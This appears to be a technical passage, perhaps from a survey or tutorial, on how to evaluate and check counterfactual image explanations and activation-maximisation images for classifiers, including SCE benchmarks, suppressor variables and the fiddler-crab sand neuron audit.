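R_true is how often the dominant feature outweighs the other, and R_actual is how often the counterfactual images change it. If the feature dominates in 80 per cent of cases but changes in only 60 per cent, the rate, R_actual divided by R_true, is 0.75. The most accurate value is 1. The paper treats higher values as better, but a method that changed the dominant feature every time would score 1.25 in this example, which overstates the feature's influence.

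The other two measures use an encoder e, which turns an image into a list of meaningful features, such as the 40 attributes in CelebA. The change from the original x to the counterfactual x′ is Δ = e(x) − e(x′), and its sparsity is

1 − avg|Δ| / max|Δ|,

where the average leaves out the largest change. If one feature changes by 4 and three others by 1, 1 and 0, the sparsity is 1 − 0.67/4, or about 0.83. Changes a hundred times smaller in the same proportions would get the same score, so sparsity does not show whether anyone could see the edit.

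For two counterfactual images of the same photograph, diversity is

1 − cos(Δ₁, Δ₂).

If one image changes only hair colour and the second only adds a beard, their diversity is 1. If the second changes both by equal amounts, the diversity falls to about 0.29.

### Repair gain

The last measure, repair gain, tests whether the images help to fix a classifier that relies on a spurious feature. It uses a procedure called counterfactual knowledge distillation, which Bender, Delzer and colleagues (2025) describe in *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples*. (Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to unrelated cues.)

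Suppose a smile classifier relies on a copyright tag. A counterfactual method removes the tag from a photograph of a smiling person, and the prediction changes to "not smiling". A teacher sees that the person is still smiling, so the edited image goes into the training set with the label "smiling". Retraining on many such images teaches the classifier to ignore the tag. If the edit had removed the smile instead, the new prediction would have been correct and the image would not have exposed an error.

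The gain is the share of the original errors that disappears, measured on test images in which the tag no longer predicts smiling:

Gain = (accuracy after − accuracy before) / error before

If accuracy rises from 60 to 80 per cent, the error halves, so the gain is 50 per cent. A negative gain means that the repair made the classifier worse. The balanced test set is important because ordinary test images usually contain the same spurious correlation as the training images. Delzer and Bender (2026) compared repair methods in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* and found that choosing between repaired models was unreliable when the validation data contained too few counterexamples.

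### How the smooth counterfactual explorer works

SCE first trains a smoother copy of the classifier, f̂, to guide the search. In principle, smoothing replaces the gradient at each image with a weighted average of the gradients at nearby images, so narrow dips have little effect. Computing that average directly would be too slow, so SCE distils the classifier into f̂ using adversarially altered images, blends of pairs of images and softened labels, and gives f̂ smoother activation functions.

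The search then works as follows:

```
f̂ ← smoothed copy of the classifier f
for k = 1 to K:
    z ← original image x
    repeat:
        z ← z − γ × gradient of f̂(denoise(z + noise))
        z ← z without changes used in answers 1 to k − 1
        z ← z with little-changed regions restored from x
    until f(z) < τ
    save z as answer k
```

Like ACE, SCE passes the gradient through a diffusion model's denoising steps. ACE restores the unchanged regions only once, after its search, which can undo some of what the search achieved. SCE restores them after every search step, which keeps the search among images with compact changes.

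The locks in the second line of the loop force each new answer to differ from the earlier ones. If the first answer removed a bow tie, the next has to leave the bow tie alone and change something else. The SCE experiments produced one or two answers per photograph.

The original classifier still determines when the search stops. In the example with the dip, a threshold τ of −0.5 would make the search continue past s = 0.3 to s = 2.5.

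### The copyright-tag test

The SCE paper compares four methods on a known flaw. A copyright tag was added to the bottom right corner of CelebA photographs so that it correlated with smiling, and ResNet-18, a small residual network, was trained on these images. The third column below is the product of the first two and gives the share of all attempts that flipped both the classifier and its copy. All values are percentages.

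| Method | Flip rate | Flips that carried over | Attempts that flipped both | Dominant rate | Sparsity | Diversity | Repair gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACE | 34.0 | 55.9 | 19.0 | 70.0 | 29.3 | 1.8 | 37.8 |
| DiME | 88.5 | 12.4 | 11.0 | 74.7 | 4.3 | 0.0 | 3.0 |
| FastDiME | 57.5 | 14.8 | 8.5 | 86.6 | 7.9 | 0.1 | 8.3 |
| SCE | 94.0 | 100.0 | 94.0 | 81.7 | 72.5 | 30.9 | 69.6 |

DiME ranks second by flip rate but last by repair gain, and the reverse is true of ACE. Most of DiME's flips depended on details of one network's weights, and its images were almost useless for repairing that network.

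SCE's lead was smaller when the classifier was a vision transformer. SCE flipped 66.5 per cent of predictions, and 63.9 per cent of those flips carried over to the copy. The repair gain was 30.9 per cent for SCE and 16.0 per cent for ACE.

Other researchers plant features for the same reason. In *Debiasing Counterfactuals In the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (2023), the planted feature is a black dot in the centre of 90 per cent of the chest X-rays that show disease. *Identifying Spurious Correlations using Counterfactual Alignment* (2023) instead builds a flaw into the classifier by combining a smile classifier with one for arched eyebrows. Counterfactual images for the combined classifier should also change the eyebrow classifier's output, which gives a simple numerical check.

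### Where SCE did not lead

Camelyon17 is a set of tissue microscope images in which all the malignant training samples came from one hospital and all the benign ones from another. SCE flipped 53 per cent of predictions on it, the lowest rate of the four methods, compared with 93 per cent for DiME. All of SCE's flips carried over to the copy, but its repair gain of 22.0 per cent was not far above FastDiME's 16.3 per cent.

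It also flipped the fewest predictions on ordinary smiles without the tag, at 81 per cent, while the other methods reached 99 or 100. On that task, ACE's changes were slightly sparser and carried over to the copy more often.

SCE's developers removed its parts one at a time on a synthetic task, in which the classifier is meant to classify the brightness of a small square but can rely on the background instead. The full method had a repair gain of 93.4 per cent. Without smoothing, the flip rate fell from 100 to 2 per cent and the gain fell to zero. The gain was 32.8 per cent without the diffusion model and 68.7 per cent without the parts that keep changes sparse. Removing the locks cut diversity from 95.5 to 7.4 per cent but lowered the gain only to 89.9 per cent, so a second counterfactual added little to the gain on this task.

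This experiment also shows that the other measures can be misleading without the flip rate. The version without smoothing had a perfect sparsity score, but only the 2 per cent of images that it flipped counted towards that score.

### How far to trust these measures

The same team designed SCE and several of the measures that favour it. SCE searches with one distilled copy of the classifier, and the non-adversarial rate is computed by testing its images on another. The locks push the images in different directions, which raises the diversity score. These are reasonable goals, but the other methods were not designed for them.

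It is harder to design a method to score well on repair gain, because the final step measures accuracy on real images. However, the gain varies a lot between experiments. The table shows the gain on the synthetic squares in three papers by overlapping teams: the one that introduced SCE, the repair study by Bender, Delzer and colleagues, and a rerun by Bender, Kunz and colleagues (2026) in *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models*. The gains in the middle column are calculated from published accuracies.

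| Method | First tests (2025) | Repair study (2025) | Rerun (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACE | 0.0 | 0.0 | 38.8 |
| DiME | 9.3 | 0.0 | 69.1 |
| FastDiME | −3.3 | 75.7 | 66.3 |
| SCE | 93.4 | 88.8 | 90.6 |

SCE did well each time, while FastDiME went from harmful to very useful. The experiments had different set-ups, and the rerun averaged four runs, across which ACE's gain varied greatly. In the repair study, ACE and SCE had almost the same gain on the copyright-tag task, about 58 per cent. A single figure for repair gain is therefore weak evidence that one method is better than another.

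In most of these tests, the teacher is also simulated, using a network trained on data without the spurious correlation. This network compares its own answer with the classifier's. SCE's developers argue that this makes the test reproducible and avoids rewarding images that merely match people's expectations. But a network may respond to changes that a person would overlook, so the gain does not show that a person could find the flaw by looking at the images.

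Bender, Delzer and colleagues tried a human teacher on the squares. Human feedback improved the classifier, but less than the simulated teacher's feedback did. Random feedback reduced its accuracy to chance. This shows that the feedback matters and that a person can provide it, at least when the images contain only a square and a background.

The 2026 rerun raises a more serious problem, because the method that flipped classifiers more often gave the smaller repair gain. The team mainly studied a newer version of Bender and Morik's diffusion autoencoder, and compared it with SCE on a hair-colour classifier that relied on the person's sex. SCE flipped both the classifier and its copy in 96.5 per cent of attempts, compared with 58.9 per cent for the autoencoder. But the repair gain was 23.4 per cent for SCE, from a single run, and 35.5 per cent for the autoencoder. This may be because, in the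 randomly chosen images, SCE often painted the faces with masks and textures that looked like neither a new hair colour nor a different sex.

Such a pattern can fool the classifier, its copy and the encoder together, because all three are neural networks that learned from similar images. The team now describes these measures as "necessary but not sufficient". The possibility of such patterns also casts doubt on an earlier example of SCE's diversity. For one smiling face, SCE produced two counterfactuals. One added heavy make-up over the smile, and the other left the smile intact but added a black outline around the face. The 2025 paper presents them as two ways to reduce the smile, but they could equally be two patterns that fool networks.

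Bender, Kunz and colleagues consider repair gain immune to this problem because a classifier learns nothing from a meaningless edit. That claim is probably too strong, since retraining on adversarial images with their original labels is a form of adversarial training, which can change the features a classifier uses. They acknowledge that the gain is coarse and depends on the teacher. The gain on hair colour was 32.7 per cent when a network judged each image, but 20.9 per cent when a person labelled whole groups of similar edits. They suggest a blinded study in which people judge unselected images from every method.

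### Liking an image and learning from it

Most human studies of counterfactual images ask people for their opinions of the images. In one such study, Augustin and colleagues recruited 30 unpaid volunteers to compare DiG-IN with DVCE on up to 30 photographs. The volunteers clearly preferred DiG-IN's images, though they rated the two methods as equal in 22.5 per cent of comparisons. They judged 76 per cent of DiG-IN's images realistic, compared with 40 per cent of DVCE's, and also gave DiG-IN higher scores for showing features of the target class and for changing mainly the object.

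The photographs were chosen at random, but the researchers left out cases where either method failed to reach a confidence of 0.8. More importantly, none of the questions had a correct answer that depended on the classifier. Participants would have to give a lower rating to an image that changed only the sand behind a crab, even if the classifier relied on the sand.

Studies of other kinds of data often have the same limitation. In *Predicting Satisfaction of Counterfactual Explanations from Human Ratings of Explanatory Qualities* (2025), 206 people rated explanations for overall satisfaction and seven qualities, such as completeness and trust. People can be satisfied with an explanation and trust it even if it is wrong.

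Tests of what people learn are rarer. *Counterfactual Explanations for Misclassified Images* (2022) found only a handful of user studies of any kind on images. One was the bird experiment by Goyal and colleagues, in which counterfactual regions had no significant advantage over a heatmap.

The most informative study is *Do Users Benefit From Interpretable Vision?* (Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues, 2022), which tested whether people could find a classifier's biases. The researchers generated pictures of two imaginary animals made of blocks, which differ in the position of their legs. In the training images, the animals' colour and the shape of the blocks also correlated with the class, while the background and posture did not. The researchers measured how much the classifier relied on each attribute by changing one at a time. Changing the legs flipped 41.7 per cent of predictions, and changing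 the colour flipped 7.1 per cent.

The classifier was an invertible network, which can turn its internal features z back into an image exactly. Each counterfactual image was made by moving z along the weight vector w of the final linear layer and inverting the result, z + αw. This required no separate generator, which could have added content of its own.

One group of participants saw these counterfactual images, and another saw a plain grid of 50 pictures sorted by the classifier's output. Everyone then judged whether each of five attributes was relevant to the classifier. The table gives the percentage of correct answers from the participants whose responses the researchers kept, 62 in the counterfactual group and 71 in the grid group.

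| Attribute | Relevant? | Counterfactual images | Plain grid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leg position | Yes | 100.0 | 85.9 |
| Animal colour | Yes | 82.3 | 59.2 |
| Block shape | Yes | 90.3 | 93.0 |
| Background | No | 79.0 | 95.8 |
| Posture | No | 71.0 | 70.4 |
| All attributes | | 84.5 | 80.8 |

The overall difference was not statistically significant. Counterfactual images did help people notice the colour bias, which was hard to see in the grid because it affected only animals with ambiguous legs. But the counterfactuals also led more people to believe the background mattered.

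The background changed slightly in the counterfactual images, by an average of 0.045 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.44 for the animal's colour and 0.66 for the legs. Of the 21 participants who mentioned this change, 12 concluded that the background was relevant. An exact, realistic image can therefore still mislead, because people may treat any change they notice as relevant.

A third group saw explanations based on automatically discovered concepts and was right only about 32 per cent of the time, which is worse than guessing. The group that saw counterfactual images did clearly better, but the group that saw the grid did nearly as well, and the grid requires only the classifier's outputs.

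People may learn more when they can edit the image themselves. In *Interactivity x Explainability* (2025), participants studying a bird classifier could edit an image and watch the prediction change. They found this overwhelming, but some used it to correct their misreading of another explanation. Their ratings of how well they understood the classifier did not differ significantly between conditions.

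### A checking procedure

The following checks go from cheap to expensive. Each includes a warning sign that should lower one's confidence in the images.

1. Look at a random sample that includes the failures, and report the flip rate over all attempts. Be suspicious if the other scores improve as the flip rate falls, because the method may be succeeding only on easy images.
2. Save each image as an ordinary file, shift or crop it slightly, and classify it again. If the original prediction returns, the flip probably depended on a fragile pattern of pixels.
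3. Undo the visible changes one at a time. If someone restores the original mouth and the classifier still answers "smiling", the new smile was not needed for the flip. If undoing a change to the background makes no difference, leave that change out of the explanation.
4. Test the images on several copies of the classifier, trained from different starting weights. A high flip rate with few flips carrying over, as with DiME in the copyright-tag test, is a strong warning. If most flips do carry over, check that the edits also make sense to a person.
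5. Plant a feature in the training images, train a classifier on them, and confirm that it relies on the feature by adding and removing it directly. Then run the counterfactual method. If it changes the face and leaves the tag alone, it could miss a similar flaw in the real classifier.
6. If people will use the images, ask them which features matter, and include some that do not. Give another group a plain grid of photographs sorted by the classifier's output. The images are not helping if people prefer them or feel more confident but give no more correct answers than the grid group.

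## Inferring the decision rule from both kinds of image

An image that passes these checks still supports only a narrow conclusion about the decision rule. A synthesised image shows that a unit's response can reach a certain level, but not how the unit responds to ordinary photographs. A counterfactual image shows that a decision boundary crosses the straight line between the photograph and its altered version. The boundary is therefore no further from the photograph than the altered version is, but it may have a quite different shape near other photographs.

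### Telling "either" from "both"

Suppose an image has two features, each measured from 0 to 1, such as how striped an animal is (a) and how upright its mane is (b). One classifier labels the image "zebra" if either feature exceeds 0.5, so its score is max(a, b) − 0.5. Another does so only if both do, so its score is min(a, b) − 0.5. The image (1, 1) gives each classifier its highest possible score. Someone who synthesises this image sees a striped animal with an upright mane and cannot tell which rule the classifier uses. This is an example of the problem described by the theorem on maxima, and a real classifier could plausibly have it.

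Repeating the search might help distinguish the two rules, because (1, 0) also maximises the "either" score, while (1, 1) is the only maximiser of the "both" score. But adding 0.01(a + b) to each score removes this difference by making (1, 1) the only maximiser of each, and it hardly moves the boundaries.

Counterfactuals distinguish the two rules. For these rules and two others that also reach their maximum at (1, 1), the table gives the smallest total change that moves one image out of the class and the smallest that moves another into it.

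| Rule for "zebra" | Leaving the class from (0.9, 0.8) | Entering it from (0.1, 0.2) |
|---|---|---|
| Either feature above 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Both features above 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Sum of the features above 1 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| b above 0.5, whatever a is | 0.3 | 0.3 |

Under "either", leaving the class requires lowering a by 0.4 and b by 0.3, whereas under "both", lowering b by 0.3 is enough. If a and b both start below their thresholds, entering the class requires raising only one of them under "either", but raising a and b under "both".

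A single counterfactual would not have been enough to identify the rule. From (0.9, 0.8), the "both" rule and the rule based on b alone lead to the same boundary point, (0.9, 0.5), so someone who saw only that image might conclude that a is irrelevant. Searching in both directions, and from photographs in which different features are strong, can help avoid this mistake.

Edits that go well past the boundary are also hard to interpret, because undoing one change at a time can make every change look unnecessary. Suppose a method turns (0.9, 0.8) into (0.2, 0.2) under the "both" rule. Restoring a alone gives (0.9, 0.2) and restoring b alone gives (0.2, 0.8), neither of which is in the class. Restoring a and b together brings the class back. A full check therefore has to try combinations of changes, and five visible changes have 32 combinations.

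Real classifiers often weigh features against one another rather than applying a strict rule. Bender and colleagues describe a classifier that relied on two cues because of a planted correlation. When an edit changed only one cue, the other still favoured the original class, and the prediction flipped about half the time. Someone who looked only at the successful flips could easily conclude that the classifier relied on one cue, so the failed edits are also evidence about its decision rule.

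### Suppressor variables

A counterfactual can also change a feature that has no relationship with the class at all. Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, analyse this problem using an example that Haufe and others introduced in 2014. Let the label z be either 1 or −1, let η be random noise, and let the classifier receive two inputs:

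x₁ = z + η and x₂ = η

On its own, x₂ does not predict the label, and the noise makes x₁ unreliable. But x₁ − x₂ = z, so a classifier that uses this difference as its score is always right. Statisticians call x₂ a suppressor variable because it improves predictions by removing noise from another variable.

In a photograph, x₁ might be the brightness of an animal's fur, which depends on both its colour and the light. The brightness of the background, x₂, might depend only on the light. In *Explainable AI needs formalization*, Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2026) name lighting, weather and objects that block the view as possible suppressors in images.

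The input (1.6, 0.6) has label 1, noise 0.6 and a score of 1. The nearest boundary point is (1.1, 1.1), so the counterfactual darkens the fur and brightens the background by the same amount. Pale fur and dark backgrounds are not correlated in the training images, but a person might conclude from this counterfactual that they are.

The problem remains even if the counterfactual must be a realistic member of the other class. The point (1.1, 1.1) is not, since every real example in this model has a score of 1 or −1. The nearest point with a score of −1 is (0.6, 1.6), which corresponds to label −1 and noise 1.6, so x₂ now changes by a full unit. Changing the label and keeping the same light would give (−0.4, 0.6), which is 2 units away, compared with about 1.41 for (0.6, 1.6), so a search for the smallest change does not return it.

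Favouring sparse changes can make this problem worse. If x₂ recorded the noise at half its size, the score would have to be x₁ − 2x₂ to cancel the noise, and the smallest absolute change would alter only x₂. Wilming and colleagues point out that the weight on a suppressor can be more than twice the weight on the informative feature.

They also analyse a more general case, in which the noise in the two inputs has standard deviations s₁ and s₂ and correlation c. The best possible linear classifier has weights in the proportion

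w₁ : w₂ = 1 : −c s₁/s₂

The nearest counterfactual therefore changes x₂ whenever c is not zero. In one plotted case, c is 0.8 and the variances are 0.8 and 0.5, which makes the two weights almost equal in size.

The 2014 paper proposes replacing the weights with the pattern, the covariance of each input with the score. In the simple example, the covariance is 1 for x₁ and 0 for x₂, so the pattern excludes the suppressor, x₂. Computing the pattern requires data as well as the network.

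Sampling from the tilted distribution gives a similar answer because it also takes the data into account. If the two labels are equally common and the noise averages zero, favouring high scores raises the average of x₁ from 0 to tanh β and leaves the average of x₂ at 0. For small β, each input's average changes by β times its covariance with the score, and these covariances form the pattern. Ordinary activation maximisation with a limit on the image's length instead gives an image in the direction (1, −1), which includes the suppressor. However, the tilted samples still show features that merely accompany a high score, such as sand.

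### What the classifier uses and what is true of the world

The classifier's score in this example changes when x₂ is edited and x₁ is kept fixed. Whether the classifier "uses" x₂ is still not obvious, because brighter light in the real world would raise both inputs equally and leave the score unchanged. Haufe and colleagues argue that such cases call into question the whole notion of a model using a feature. But a decision rule also covers images that would never occur, so it still makes sense to say that the classifier uses x₂. The counterfactual correctly describes the function, but it is a mistake to treat it as a statement about the data.

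This distinction affects whether one should retrain the classifier to ignore the background. Sand behind a crab helps a classifier because sand and crabs appear together in the training images, whereas background brightness helps because it cancels out the lighting. Retraining could therefore fix errors in the crab case but cause them in the lighting case. Haufe and colleagues describe the same ambiguity in hiring, where a weight on a protected attribute may mean that a model exploits the attribute or that the model removes the attribute's influence from other variables.

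A useful test is whether the feature alone predicts the class in real photographs, as sand should and a pure suppressor should not. However, features that matter only in combination can also fail this test. Suppose two independent features each appear in half of the images, and the correct label depends on whether exactly one of them is present. Neither feature alone predicts the label, but both are needed to determine it. Wilming and colleagues do not cover such interactions, and they acknowledge that real suppressors may carry some information about the class.

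A feature can also indicate a class without causing it. A pacemaker on a chest X-ray is a sign of heart disease, so editing it out of the image might change the classifier's output to "healthy", but removing it from the patient would not cure the disease. Haufe and colleagues warn against using counterfactuals to choose real-world interventions, because an edit that changes the model's output does not necessarily change the outcome the model predicts.

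Some methods are designed to make the images reflect the real difference between classes more closely. *Counterfactual Visual Explanation via Causally-Guided Adversarial Steering* (2025) adds a constraint that discourages changes to spurious factors. This may help someone who wants to learn about the classes, but it can hide the changes to spurious factors that an auditor needs to see.

### From a unit to the decision

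An image synthesised to activate an inner unit may also reveal little about the decision rule, because the classifier's answer may not depend on that unit. For example, a unit that raises the logits of two classes equally does not affect which of them scores higher. Even a unit that favours one class may be redundant if other units provide the same evidence.

The usual way to test a unit's effect on the output is ablation, which sets the unit's activation to zero and measures the change. *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018) argues that units selective for one class matter for the accuracy of particular classes, which an average over all classes can hide. It responds to experiments suggesting that such units might be unimportant or even harmful, and that finding their optimal inputs might be misleading. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*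 (2020) adds that ablation has limited meaning, because the network learned its other weights with the unit present.

A unit may matter mainly near its maximum activation or across its whole range. *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* (2024) measures how much of a neuron's effect on accuracy and loss comes from the images that activate it most. If every image mattered equally, the top 1 per cent of images would account for 1 per cent of the effect. The closer a neuron's share is to 1 per cent, the less its synthesised image shows about its role.

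Flovik (2025), in *SALVE*, combines activation maximisation with changes to the network's weights. The study trained a sparse autoencoder on the last hidden layer of a small residual network with ten classes, then synthesised images for its features. One image had the shape and texture of a golf ball. To test what a feature does, Flovik changed each final-layer weight w according to

w′ = w × max(0, 1 − α|c|)

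where c measures how strongly the feature contributes to the activation that the weight multiplies, and α sets the strength of the suppression. Replacing the minus sign with a plus enhances the feature.

Suppressing the main feature for "church" reduced that class's accuracy to nearly zero and had little effect on other classes. In a picture that contained both a church and a golf ball, it changed the answer from "church" to "golf ball". This shows that the answer depended on the feature, but it is weak evidence for the visual interpretation, because a different weight edit, computed from a single example image without using any features, disabled the class about as well.

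The "tower" feature is more informative. It was often active for both churches and petrol pumps, some of which are shaped like columns. Suppressing it lowered accuracy for petrol pumps but had little effect on accuracy for churches, so activity alone would have been misleading about which class relied on it. Flovik suggests that the classifier can still recognise churches by other features, such as steeples and stained glass. This resembles the "either" rule, though confirming it would require suppressing several features together.

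Flovik also measures how much suppression it takes to bring a class's logit to zero, leaving out its constant term. Suppose two activations contribute 6 and −2 to the logit, with c equal to 0.5 and 0.1. The threshold then solves

6(1 − 0.5α) − 2(1 − 0.1α) = 0,

which gives α ≈ 1.43. The answer can flip sooner, because the logit only has to fall below a rival's. This simple calculation worked reasonably well for the residual network but poorly for a vision transformer, in which the stronger suppression often reduced weights all the way to zero.

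Removing evidence and adding it can have different effects. In *Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence* (2025), removing a concept from a network's representation of a driveway did not change the prediction in either of two tests. Adding another concept then changed the prediction to an apartment building in one test and a runway in the other, with confidences of 22 and 57 per cent. Since each addition followed a removal, these tests do not show whether the addition alone would have changed the prediction.

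One can also choose the units by their influence before synthesising an image. *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features* (2025) first identifies the neurons that contribute to a prediction, then uses MACO to maximise the sum of their activations. This avoids explaining irrelevant units, but the synthesised image may combine features that do not occur together in the photograph.

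### Making the effect of an intervention visible

A change in the answer shows that a unit matters without showing what it represents. Gu, Beattie and colleagues (2026), in *From Activation to Intervention*, therefore change a sparse-autoencoder feature and turn the altered representation back into an image. If h is the network's representation of an image patch, z is the feature's activation there and w is its direction, the edited representation is

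h′ = h + (γ − 1)zw

Setting γ = 0 removes the feature's contribution, and setting γ = 2 doubles it. The formula adds only this change in contribution to the original representation, so the autoencoder's other reconstruction errors are not included. A separately trained decoder then turns the result into an image.

The photographs that most strongly activated one feature showed birds with pale tail feathers, but the feature could also have represented the tail's position or flight. Increasing the feature made the tail whiter, which supports the view that it represents colour.

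To test such explanations, the researchers gave GPT-5.6-Terra, an AI model, different kinds of evidence about 1,000 features and asked it which of two similar photographs activated each feature more. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for DINOv3 features; guessing would give 50%.

| Evidence about the feature | Bird photographs | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Text description | 62.8 | 74.1 |
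| Photographs with high activation | 66.3 | 74.7 |
| High activation and reconstructions | 68.2 | 71.4 |
| High and low activation | 73.0 | 76.9 |
| High and low activation and reconstructions | 74.8 | 76.2 |

The reconstructions improved accuracy on birds but slightly reduced it on ImageNet. Photographs with low activation helped much more and don't require a decoder. Across four datasets and two encoders, adding reconstructions to both kinds of photograph improved accuracy in seven of eight comparisons, usually by one or two points.

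The interventions were also imprecise. When the researchers tried to raise or lower a patch feature, its response moved in the intended direction only 64.4 per cent of the time. The figure was 87.0 per cent for whole-image features, which they controlled through combinations of patch features. Since neither encoder assigns classes, the study connects features to visible properties but not to a classifier's outputs. To claim that a classifier outputs "petrol pump" because of a tower-like shape, one would need both this kind of evidence and an intervention like Flovik's.

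Khan, Tariq and colleagues (2025), in *Faithful Counterfactual Visual Explanations (FCVE)*, try to make both connections at once. Their method finds the filters a classifier needs to keep its prediction and those whose activations must change for it to predict another class, then decodes the altered activations into an image. The decoder determines how those activations appear in the image, so it is worth checking that the classifier predicts the same class from the decoded image as from the altered activations.

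### Starting activation maximisation from a photograph

*Feature Accentuation* (2024) makes activation maximisation describe a unit's response to a particular image. Like DeepDream, it starts from a real photograph x₀, but it targets a chosen unit and limits how far the image can drift:

maximise E[a(τ(x)) − λ‖h(τ(x)) − h(τ(x₀))‖]

Here h is the list of activations in an early layer, and each random transformation τ applies to both images. Penalising changes to the pixels produced faint patterns across the whole image, and penalising changes to a late layer's activations allowed distortions. Penalising changes to an early layer's activations worked best, because it kept the photograph recognisable but allowed visible changes in the areas that excite the unit. The method also uses the Fourier basis and averages each step over 16 random crops.

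In the earlier example with two features, starting from (0.9, 0.4) distinguishes the two rules, which (1, 1) could not. The "either" score depends on the larger feature, so the search raises a, while the "both" score depends on the smaller one, so the search raises b. However, if the unit is the class the network already predicts, accentuation usually moves the image further into that class, because it doesn't search for a boundary.

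This is useful for investigating mistakes. One network had classified a photograph of a barber shop as a truck, and strengthening the "truck" logit turned folds in a curtain into the side of a truck. But the search will strengthen almost any feature, whether or not the photograph contains it. Maximising "school bus" from a photograph of an iguana produced bus-like features, although that logit was among those the iguana suppressed most. Conversely, a photograph that already maximises the unit would not change.

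The proposed solution is a mask that hides changes in areas where a heatmap shows little influence on the unit. The heatmap's scale comes from many photographs, because scaling the heatmap separately for each photograph would make even trivial influences look important. With this mask, the result also depends on the heatmap method.

The paper also tested whether people could use these images to predict which of two similar photographs excited a unit more. They were right 58.4 per cent of the time with accentuated images, 55.9 per cent with photographs that strongly excited the unit and 50.3 per cent with no explanation. The paper reports a significant advantage for accentuation (p = 0.021), but this is hard to reconcile with its standard errors of about 5 points, so the result is promising at best.

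### Connecting units to a generator

In *Linking in Style*, Wehrheim, Osuna-Vargas and Kaschube (2024) use a GAN to show what happens when a unit's activation changes. They generated 5,000 images for each of several classes, recorded the activations in a classifier's last hidden layer, and fitted a linear function that predicts the generator's code from these activations. Changing one activation gives a new code and a new image. They fed this image back into the classifier to measure whether the visible change affects its answer.

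For a residual network with 2,048 units in that layer, they counted a unit as relevant to a class if changing it altered the class's probability by an average of more than 0.15 over 100 images. Some units were relevant to several dog breeds, and one of these changed the colour and the length of the snout. No single unit was relevant to "Border Collie", so explaining that class one unit at a time would miss how the network recognises it.

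Wehrheim and colleagues used the same link to display a counterfactual path, moving the activations towards another breed until the classifier gave the generated image the new label. Images just before and after the boundary looked the same to people, although the probabilities changed abruptly. Measurements along the whole path showed more of what changed. Between a pug and a Chihuahua, the ears grew steadily, but the brightness levelled off after the boundary.

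The linear link can itself produce a suppressor problem. Suppose one unit responds to snout length plus lighting and another responds only to lighting. The best prediction of snout length subtracts the second unit from the first, so raising the lighting unit alone makes the generator draw a shorter snout. A person would misread the lighting unit as a snout unit. Checking how the unit responds to the new image, and to real photographs with different lighting, would help expose the mistake. Real photographs matter because the published analysis used only generated images. The method also does not yet work on vision transformers.

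## Audits of trained classifiers

Nobody knows in advance which flaws an existing classifier has, so auditors cannot compare the images they generate with a planted feature. They have to check what the images suggest against other evidence, such as real photographs or simple edits with a known effect. Published audits differ a lot in how much of this checking they include.

### Sand behind the fiddler crab

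Earlier researchers had inspected synthesised images and heatmaps for neurons in the last hidden layer of a ResNet-50, a residual network with 50 layers. They labelled neuron 870 "spurious" for the class "fiddler crab" because it seemed to respond to the background. Augustin and colleagues investigated what in the background activates the neuron and whether the classifier's confidence depends on it.

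They did this with neuron counterfactuals, which change a photograph to raise or lower one neuron's activation. The method is DiG-IN's counterfactual search with the mask reversed, so it protects the crab instead of the background. To raise the activation a, the search solves

maximise a(D(z)) − λ₁‖S′ ⊙ (z − E(x))‖² − λ₂‖S ⊙ (D(z) − x)‖²

As before, x is the photograph, z is the compressed image, E compresses and D decompresses. The masks S and S′ are near 1 only on the crab. To lower the activation, the search minimises a with the same penalties. These penalties discourage changes to the crab but do not prevent them. In practice, the crab changed very little.

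Raising the activation made the sand more prominent, and lowering it removed the sand. The table gives the neuron's activation for six test photographs, with the classifier's confidence in "fiddler crab" in brackets.

| Photograph | Original | Activation lowered | Activation raised |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.24 (0.93) | 0.02 (0.04) | 5.74 (0.99) |
| 2 | 1.88 (0.99) | 0.14 (0.34) | 4.12 (0.99) |
| 3 | 2.31 (0.97) | 0.03 (0.22) | 4.48 (0.99) |
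| 4 | 3.41 (0.90) | 0.20 (0.00) | 5.44 (0.99) |
| 5 | 1.43 (0.86) | 0.07 (0.30) | 4.19 (0.98) |
| 6 | 1.31 (0.86) | 0.17 (0.16) | 3.10 (0.95) |

Removing the sand lowered the average confidence from 0.92 to 0.18, although the crab was still there. Adding sand could not raise the confidence much further because it was already close to 1.

The neuron is probably not the only cause of the drop in confidence. Photograph 4 kept more of the neuron's activation than photograph 2 but lost all its confidence, while photograph 2 kept about a third of its confidence. Replacing the sand also changes the activations of other neurons, and the new background may be evidence for another class. The edits are therefore better evidence that the background matters than that this neuron does. Setting the neuron to zero without editing the photograph would help to separate the two effects.

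An earlier method, which used no generative model, had also maximised neuron 870. Starting from photograph 1, it reached an activation of 9.76, but the confidence in "fiddler crab" fell to 0.00. The class's logit depends on every neuron in the layer, and the resulting image consisted mostly of artificial patterns, which may have lowered the confidence by disrupting the other neurons. The drop therefore does not show that neuron 870 counts against the class. DiG-IN's image reached a lower activation but kept the crab recognisable, so it better indicates what the neuron contributes in ordinary photographs.

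Other neurons gave less consistent results. For one photograph of an American alligator, raising a background neuron's activation from 3.36 to 7.80 cut the classifier's confidence in the correct class from 0.60 to 0.07, and lowering it to 0.19 cut the confidence to 0.08. For gondolas, lowering a background neuron's activation left the confidence at 0.87 or higher in five of six photographs, presumably because other features were enough to identify the class.

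Augustin and colleagues also used heatmaps to measure how much of each neuron's activation came from outside the object in the edited images. The share was 86 per cent for neuron 870 and 50 per cent for neuron 952, which the earlier researchers had labelled as responding to the crab itself. The search protects the object and changes the background, which tends to inflate both figures, so the difference between them is more informative than either alone.

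Six photographs are too few to estimate precisely how often the classifier depends on sand. Even if they were a random sample, all six falling below a confidence of 0.5 would be compatible with only about 61 per cent of crab photographs doing so. All six also contain a crab, so they cannot show whether sand alone is enough for the classifier to output "fiddler crab".

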